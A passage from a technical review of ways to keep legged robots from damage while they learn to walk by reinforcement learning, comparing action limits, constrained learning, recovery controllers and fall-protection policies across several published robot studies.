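More recent projects that learn on the robot have mostly kept a fixed limit and tried to make learning safer in other ways. In *Gait in Eight*, Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) trained HoneyBadger, a 12 kg quadruped, to walk from scratch in eight minutes. They clipped each joint's target to a maximum distance from the standing pose and then filtered the commands. Without the filter, early policies made jittery movements that the team considered unsafe for the robot, similar to those Meijdam blamed for broken gears. *A Walk in the Park* had found that a filter slowed learning in simulation. Bohlinger and colleagues used one that smooths slow movements heavily and fast ones very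 little, so the robot can still react quickly.

They also tested a more structured controller, which moves the feet in a steady trot on the spot while the policy adds a limited offset to each foot's position. In simulation, with speed as the goal, this controller reached about 0.75 m/s with no falls, while the joint-angle controller reached 1.5 m/s but fell several times. When the target was only 0.5 m/s, both performed about equally well and the trotting controller again never fell, so the extra freedom of the joint-angle controller justified the added risk of falling only when the task required high speed.

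HoneyBadger's 1.5 m/s, also reached with a fixed range, is three times the speed at which learning with a fixed range levelled off in Smith and colleagues' simulation. The robots, learning algorithms and limits all differ, so the two speeds aren't directly comparable. Still, a robot with a fixed range can evidently go faster than a slow walk if engineers choose a suitable width.

Another approach is to begin with a policy that can already walk. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) calls learning from scratch on hardware likely to be "highly unsafe and time-consuming". The researchers trained policies in simulation, then trained them further in more than 100 runs on a Go1, a robot arm and a small race car. They found that a policy can get rapidly worse after the move to hardware. Because the critic learned from the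 simulator, it overestimates the value of some actions on the real robot. Training then favours those actions, which take the robot into situations where the critic is even less accurate.

As and colleagues limit how quickly the policy changes, not how far the joints may move. The critic updates 20 times for each policy update, and each policy update is small. Suppose every critic update removes 10% of its remaining error. After one update, 90% of the error can still mislead the policy, but after 20 updates only 12% can. When the team updated both networks equally often and at the same rate, learning was unstable and failed to improve performance on all three robots. On the Go1, letting the original policy walk for 5,000 steps before changing it also helped, by giving the critic some real data to learn from.

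The Go1's commanded forward speed was at most 0.5 m/s, a third of the usual range in that simulator. The team narrowed the range during simulated training mainly to produce a less robust policy with room for improvement, rather than for safety. A policy trained with the usual range worked well on the robot without further learning. People still had to reset the robots and monitor their safety.

Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka (2026) restrict learning more tightly in *SHOES*. They fitted a Go2 with human shoes, which made it walk poorly, and let it adapt for 30,000 steps, or ten minutes. They froze the original network, which has about 190,000 weights, and trained a much smaller one to adjust the original's internal signals. The smaller network can multiply each signal by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 and add or subtract at most 0.5. Its corrections start at zero, so the robot's average commands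 initially match the original policy's exactly.

The robot, wearing shoes and commanded to walk backwards at 0.30 m/s, reached 0.10 m/s before learning and 0.25 m/s afterwards. Tsuruhara and colleagues report no damage and no emergency stops during the ten minutes. The bounds may be only partly responsible for this, since the robot could walk from the start and the software kept directing it towards points inside a 3 m by 2 m area. The bounds also apply to signals inside the network, not to the joints, and a further correction to the joint commands has no fixed limit.

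The team also varied the width of the bounds in simulation, with one run per setting. Tighter bounds gave a smaller improvement. With no bounds at all, the robot did no better than before learning, at about 67% of its barefoot speed. It settled into a way of moving that avoided falls but was much slower than commanded, whereas the Go1 had become wilder with its full action range. Too much freedom can therefore keep a robot from improving in a short learning session, even when it doesn't endanger the robot.

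A method that starts from a working gait is less suitable when the robot falls often. The SHOES system can't stand the robot up after a fall, so training stops until an operator does it by hand. Tsuruhara and colleagues suggest adding a safety tether or a learned way of getting up. They also describe *Robot Trains Robot*, a 2025 project in which a robot arm kept a humanoid safe while it learned.

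## Guarding an unrestricted controller: recovery policies and fall protection

Narrow ranges, safe sets and growing limits all protect a robot by restricting its controller. Engineers can instead leave the controller unrestricted and add a guard, a separate mechanism that prevents falls or makes them less harmful. The main argument for a guard is that the same movement can be dangerous or helpful depending on the robot's state. A long, quick step may topple a robot that is standing still but save one that somebody has just pushed. A limit on step length rules out both, whereas a guard that monitors balance can allow the second.

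Guarding a controller is difficult because the guard has to work when the controller has already gone wrong. A guard can penalize falls during training, take over the robot just before a fall, or change how the robot lands once it is falling.

### Learning under a safety limit

Constrained learning gives the policy a second goal, which is to keep some measure of danger within a limit. Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, used it on Minitaur, a 7 kg four-legged robot with eight motors. They allowed the body to pitch by 15° and roll by 30°, and defined the safety margin as the smaller of the two remaining angles:

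f = min(15° − |pitch|, 30° − |roll|)

Training then maximises the average of

reward + λ × f

where λ sets how much safety counts. The algorithm raises λ when the average margin is negative and lowers it when the margin is positive. Engineers therefore don't have to find the right weight by repeating the whole training on the robot.

In three runs on flat ground, Minitaur learned to walk forwards and backwards in about an hour and a half. Two runs needed no human help, and the third needed two manual resets because the robot got stuck in a corner. An earlier system had needed hundreds of interventions in a single run. On a foam mattress and on doormats full of crevices, training took about five hours and needed 20 to 30 manual resets.

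These figures count human help, not falls. Minitaur could fall many times without anybody touching it because it had a hand-designed program for standing up, which took more than 12 seconds. Ha and colleagues counted falls only in simulation, where the robot fell about 40 times with the safety limit and over 100 times without it. A fixed penalty with the best weight led to fewer falls than the safety limit, but finding that weight took repeated training runs.

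Much of the reduction in human help probably came from another part of the system, the software that chose which task to practise. The robot learned forward and backward walking as separate tasks, and the software always picked the one that would take it towards the middle of the training area. In simulation, this cut the number of times the robot left the area by 90 to 95%.

### Why a constrained learner has to fail first

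A constrained learner can only avoid dangers it has learned to predict. Minitaur's software had one critic for reward and another for safety, and both began with random weights. Raising λ at the start would only have given more influence to a meaningless estimate. The safety critic needed examples of actions that tilted the robot too far, and at first those came from near-random movements.

A robot can learn from a lean that it recovers from, so measuring tilt lets it learn with fewer falls than counting falls does. It can still fall too often early in training, as happened in Smith and colleagues' simulations of constrained learning.

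The limit also applies to an average. Suppose that at some moment nine runs in ten have a margin of 10°, while in the tenth the robot is lying on its side with a margin of −60°. The average is 3°, which satisfies the limit.

Some constrained learners never learn to stay within their limit on falls. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) gave two of them a limit of one fall per 20 episodes in simulation. Both met it with an easy robot but exceeded it with two harder ones. On a simulated Go1, one was still falling in 96% of episodes at the end of training, and over the whole run it fell about twice as often as a learner with no limit. The limit counted only actual falls, which are a poorer signal than Minitaur's tilt, but versions that counted every step outside a safe region also exceeded their limit on the Go1.

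### A second controller that takes over

A recovery policy is a separate controller that takes over when the robot is close to falling and hands back control when the danger has passed. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, tested one on a real A1. The recovery controller took over if any of these conditions held:

- The body was lower than 20 cm or higher than 30 cm.
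- It pitched or rolled by more than about 15°.
- It moved sideways faster than 0.5 m/s.
- It rolled faster than about 29° per second.

Returning control to the learning policy too early can put the robot back in danger. In simulation, the software therefore used a simplified model of the robot to predict what the policy would do next, and returned control only if it predicted that the robot would stay out of danger. The table shows how the length of this prediction affected one task, walking with the feet close together as on a catwalk.

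| How far ahead the software looked | Falls | Steps under recovery | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 551 | 106,000 | 1,517 |
| 0.16 seconds | 335 | 116,000 | 1,575 |
| 0.32 seconds | 204 | 194,000 | 1,433 |

Looking further ahead prevented falls with little loss of reward. When Yang and colleagues instead made the recovery controller take over earlier, by halving the limits on sideways speed and rolling speed, falls dropped only from 335 to 275 and the reward fell by more than half. The policy had too little freedom left to learn the task.

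The real A1 couldn't run the predictions fast enough, so the recovery controller kept control for one second each time it took over. The robot learned three tasks.

| Task | Learning time | Falls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking efficiently | 45 minutes | 0 | 34% less energy than the standard trot |
| Walking with feet close together | 29 minutes | 0 | Feet 41% closer together |
| Balancing on two legs | 28 minutes | Fewer than 5 | Up to four jumps in a row instead of two |

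These times add up to 102 minutes, although the abstract gives 115. In the first task, the share of steps under recovery fell from 20% to almost zero, so the policy learned to manage without help. In the balancing task, which started from a policy trained in simulation, the share was still about 67% at the end.

The learning policy chose only the timing of the steps and, in the second task, how far apart to place the feet, while a conventional controller calculated the motor torques. That structure must have prevented many falls by itself. But the researchers say that methods with the same structure and no recovery controller couldn't complete even the ten attempts needed for one update without falling. The recovery controller therefore seems to have prevented falls that the structure alone would not have.

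The rule for when the recovery controller takes over also mattered. The team also tried Recovery RL, an earlier method that has a recovery controller but uses a neural network to predict danger. While learning to walk with its feet close together, the A1 had no falls during the first update with either method. But Recovery RL gave the policy far less chance to learn, because its recovery controller was active for 75.6% of the steps, compared with 6.8% for the new method.

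Setting up the guard also carried some risk. The team adjusted the takeover conditions on the real A1 while a random policy controlled it, and the fall counts cover only the learning that followed.

### How takeovers distort learning

When a recovery controller takes over from the policy, it can reinforce the wrong behaviour. PPO and similar methods make an action more likely if it led to a better result than expected, which makes sense only if the policy's action produced the result. Suppose the policy tips the robot forwards and would lean further, but the recovery controller takes over and brings the robot upright. If the software records the policy's intended action with that good result, training may make the policy more likely to lean.

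Yang and colleagues recorded the intended action in this way and subtracted 1 from the reward at every recovery step. The penalty discourages takeovers, but it doesn't correct the mismatch between action and result, and somebody has to choose its size.

*SafeExplorer* corrects the mismatch by leaving recovery steps out of part of the calculation. The probability of a whole run is a product of the probabilities of the policy's actions, the recovery controller's actions and the robot's physical responses. Changing the policy's weights changes only the first of these. The direction in which to change the weights is therefore the average of

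(Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)) × R

where the sum covers only the steps that the policy controlled, π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability it gave to its action at step t, and R is the total reward for the run. If the recovery controller handled 20 steps out of 100, the update adjusts the policy's other 80 choices but judges them by what happened in all 100. An action that led to a takeover still counts against the policy, because the robot earns no reward during recovery.

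An older correction keeps the recovery steps and reweights them by the ratio of the two controllers' probabilities of taking each action. It fails when the recovery controller always takes the same action in a given situation, because there is then no probability distribution over actions to supply the denominator.

The new formula is exact for the reward the robot earns with its guard active, but it doesn't directly train the policy to work without the guard. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore widen the region where the policy has control as training goes on. On the simulated Go1, at its normal height, the recovery controller takes over at a tilt of about 3° at first and about 11° at the end. This resembles the growing limit in APRL, but it applies to the robot's posture instead of its commands.

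They also made two other changes. One calculates the value of a state where a takeover begins directly, using

V(takeover) = 0.99ᵏ × V(return)

where k is the number of recovery steps. A recovery of 20 steps, about the average on the Go1, keeps 82% of the value, while one of 159 steps, the average on a harder robot, keeps only 20%. The policy therefore has a strong reason to avoid situations that take long to recover from. The other change trains the policy to copy the recovery controller's actions, but only from recoveries that succeeded.

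### Fewer falls, but only in simulation

Daneshmand and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation, on HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner that moves in a plane), Ant (a simple four-legged robot) and a model of the Go1. They trained each robot ten times with *SafeExplorer* and ten times with ordinary PPO.

| Robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with *SafeExplorer* | Reduction | Falls while training the recovery controller | Reduction counting all falls |
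|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 255 times | 168 | 21 times |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43 times | 17,723 | 2.0 times |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21 times | 5,469 | 2.8 times |

The reduction in falls is much smaller if the count includes the falls that happened while training the recovery controller. A team that trains the controller in simulation can leave those falls out, because they damage no hardware, provided the controller still works on the real robot. A team can also reuse one recovery controller for many learning runs, which spreads its training falls across them.

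Even 830 falls would be far too many for most real walking robots. The Go1's training corresponds to about 44 hours of walking, so it fell about once every three minutes with *SafeExplorer*, compared with once every nine seconds with PPO. Daneshmand and colleagues accept that learning from scratch would take too long on hardware, and don't claim the method is practical there yet.

The corrected formula's contribution is also unclear. A version without any of the three changes fell 3 to 11 times as often as the full method, but that comparison doesn't show how much each change helped. Adding the correction alone gave the lowest reward of any version on HalfCheetah. On Ant, where almost 9% of recoveries ended in a fall, copying successful recoveries seems to have mattered most. The full method reached the target reward in all ten runs, while no version without this step did so in more than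 two.

*SafeExplorer* also had far fewer falls than a method based on the earlier A1 work. That method used the same records and penalty as Yang and colleagues, but not their way of predicting when to hand back control, so the comparison is weak evidence of how their complete system would have performed.

### When a recovery controller makes things worse

The most useful negative results come from a fourth simulated robot, Walker2D, which has two legs and falls quickly. Daneshmand and colleagues first measured in how many of 200 near-falls each of three recovery controllers could save the robot. They then used each controller as the guard during learning.

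| Near-falls that the recovery controller caught | Falls during learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery controller | 37,954 | 848 |
| 97% | 9,634 | 636 |
| 72% | 120,080 | 29 |
| 58% | 115,608 | 30 |

A recovery controller that caught 72% of near-falls tripled the number of falls and almost stopped the robot from learning. One likely reason is that it took over very often. A controller that succeeds 72% of the time has only a 19% chance of getting through five takeovers in a row without a fall, compared with 86% for one that succeeds 97% of the time. Frequent takeovers also mean that the learning policy rarely keeps control long enough to improve. Some takeovers may also have been unnecessary because the learning policy would have recovered without them.

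Daneshmand and colleagues recommend testing a recovery controller on near-falls before using it. Falls in simulation do no damage, but repeating the 200 simulated tests on a robot would mean about six falls with the best controller and 84 with the worst.

Even a good recovery controller can't prevent a fall if it doesn't take over in time. In their first Walker2D experiments, the team measured danger by combining the body's height and tilt into one number. The robot could collapse straight down without that number reaching the takeover level, and 61% of the falls occurred in episodes where the recovery controller never took over. The team fixed this by rescaling height and tilt so that each reached the same value at the point of falling.

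Switching to the recovery controller can also unbalance the robot. Yang and colleagues found more falls in simulation when Laikago, the A1's heavier predecessor, learned to pace, a gait that moves both legs on one side together. The recovery controller used a different gait, and the sudden switch made the robot wobble.

A policy that learns with a recovery controller may still need it after training, so a team may have to keep the controller on the robot permanently. On the Go1, the recovery controller was still active in about 5% of steps at the end of training, and without it the finished policy fell in 39% of ten-second episodes. On Walker2D, switching off the best recovery controller cut the reward from 636 to 260.

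### Limiting the damage from a fall

The last kind of guard is meant to protect the robot's most fragile parts when a fall can't be prevented. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents one for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. A small neural network monitors the robot while it walks under its normal controller. When the network predicts that a fall is unavoidable, a second policy takes over to land the robot with as little damage as possible.

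The team trained both networks in simulation. To produce realistic falls, they subjected a walking G1 to pushes, slips, trips, delays, noisy sensors and errors in its physical settings, and recorded 81,920 falls. The fall predictor reads the body's tilt and rotation and the joints' angles and speeds 50 times a second.

Nobody can say exactly when a stumble becomes an unavoidable fall, so the team did not label that moment. They labelled the first two-thirds of each recording as safe and a short period before impact as falling, and excluded the part in between from training. The length of the falling period controls how early the warning comes.

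| Final period labelled as falling | Average warning before impact | Safe moments that triggered a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.29 seconds | 0.04% |
| 0.2 seconds | 0.41 seconds | 0.06% |
| 0.4 seconds | 0.70 seconds | 0.16% |

A false alarm would probably bring down a robot that could have stayed up, because the landing policy usually pulls in the legs and lowers the body. At 50 checks a second, a rate of 0.06% would mean almost two false alarms a minute if they were evenly spread. Ordinary walking should cause far fewer, since the test recordings came from robots under heavy disturbance. In push tests on the real G1, the predictor gave no false alarms.

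### A model of which parts break

The landing policy learns from a score that gives some parts of the robot much more weight than others. Meng and colleagues set the weights according to each part's replacement cost and how essential it is to the robot.

| Part | Weight on contact force |
|---|---|
| Head and hands | 1,000 |
| Shins and shoulders | 1 |
| Torso, thighs and elbows | 0.5 |

The score weights a force of 10 newtons on the head as heavily as 20,000 newtons on the torso. It also penalises the largest single impact, forces at the joints, and torques above each motor's limit. The policy learned to lower the pelvis first, brace with the elbows and turn the hands away from the floor. It also twisted the waist through 180°, which a person couldn't do.

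The team simulated more than 5,000 falls and compared the policy with three simpler responses: letting the walking controller keep running, holding a standing pose with the arms and legs close to the body, and switching the motors to damping, so that they resisted movement without holding a position.

| Response to a fall | Peak contact force (N) | Peak joint torque (N·m) | Contact with head or hands |
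|---|---|---|---|
| Walking controller carries on | 4,036 | 613 | 99% |
| Standing pose | 3,132 | 402 | 82% |
| Damping | 3,138 | 304 | 56% |
| *SafeFall* | 1,279 | 132 | 0.7% |

The abstract's reductions of 68.3% in contact force and 78.4% in torque come from simulation, although the abstract mentions the physical G1 just before giving them. Both figures use the worst response as the baseline. Against damping, which is easy to add to a robot, the reductions are 59% and 57%.

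On the real G1, the team pushed the robot, made it step off a 30 cm platform and tripped it while it ran at 3 m/s. The peak impulse, or force added up over a tenth of a second, was 286 newton-seconds with *SafeFall*, 22% lower than the 367 with damping. The reduction in simulation was similar, at 18%, although the impulse was measured over a much shorter interval. The paper doesn't report how many falls the hardware figures include, or compare how often parts broke.

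*SafeFall* works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground. On stairs and ledges, where falls often do the most damage, the robot would need cameras to see where it was about to land.

### Does protection allow bolder experiments?

Meng and colleagues argue that this protection lets researchers try more aggressive controllers without fear of wrecking the robot, but they did not test this. A direct test would train the same controller with and without fall protection, then compare the repairs needed and the final performance.

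More aggressive control probably means more falls, which could cancel the benefit. If damage were proportional to impulse, a 22% reduction in impulse would allow only about 28% more falls for the same total damage. DyRET's falls increased by far more than that when the team widened its parameter ranges. But damage isn't simply proportional to impulse, since one hard blow to the head could do more damage than dozens of falls onto the torso. Keeping the head off the floor may therefore reduce damage by much more than it reduces impulse.

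Protecting one part can also put more load on others, as the Oslo team found with DyRET. *SafeFall* has the robot land on its torso, thighs and elbows, which may tolerate a few falls but not hundreds. A softer landing can't prevent wear that happens before the fall, such as the gear damage on Leo.

Learning creates a further problem for the fall predictor. When the team switched the G1 to a walking controller with a different style, the landing policy still halved the peak contact force compared with damping, but they had to retrain the predictor for the new style. A policy that is still learning keeps changing its style. Early in training, it might stagger in ways that the predictor misclassifies as a fall, or fall in ways that the predictor doesn't detect.

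The argument is therefore most convincing for testing a controller that already walks fairly well, where falls are rare but a single fall could be very expensive. Nobody has yet shown that this kind of protection would be enough for a robot that learns from scratch and falls hundreds of times.

### What each guard needs in advance

The three guards require different kinds of preparation.

| Guard | What engineers need beforehand | How it can fail |
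|---|---|---|
| Constrained learning | A measure of danger that rises before a fall, and a robot that can survive early falls | The policy falls while learning what to avoid, or never meets the limit |
| Recovery policy | A fallback controller that nearly always works, and a trigger that fires in time | It takes over too late, fails to save the robot, or leaves the policy dependent on it |
| Fall protection | A reliable warning, and a model of which parts break | A false alarm causes a fall, or the landing overloads a part that the model considers strong |

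Constrained learning needs the least preparation but protects the robot least at the start, so it suits a light, sturdy robot like Minitaur that can get up by itself. A recovery policy can protect the robot from the first step, but only if somebody has already worked out how to keep it upright. Fall protection doesn't require that, so it is more useful for a humanoid that no controller can save once it has tipped too far.

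A team could use a recovery policy first and a landing policy as a last resort. Serious damage would then depend on both failing, but they could easily fail together. A faulty tilt sensor might prevent both from detecting the danger, and a ledge might cause both the recovery step and the planned landing to fail.

None of these guards has a safety proof like SafeOpt's, and they do little about gradual wear. Ha and colleagues had to filter Minitaur's commands separately to protect the motors from jerky movements.

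A robot with a guard still needs a simple, cautious controller. On the real A1, Yang and colleagues tried a neural network as the recovery policy, but a conventional controller tuned in simulation worked better. They suspect it was less sensitive to the reality gap because it had fewer adjustable parameters. The learning policy could explore more freely partly because this simpler controller was there to rescue it.
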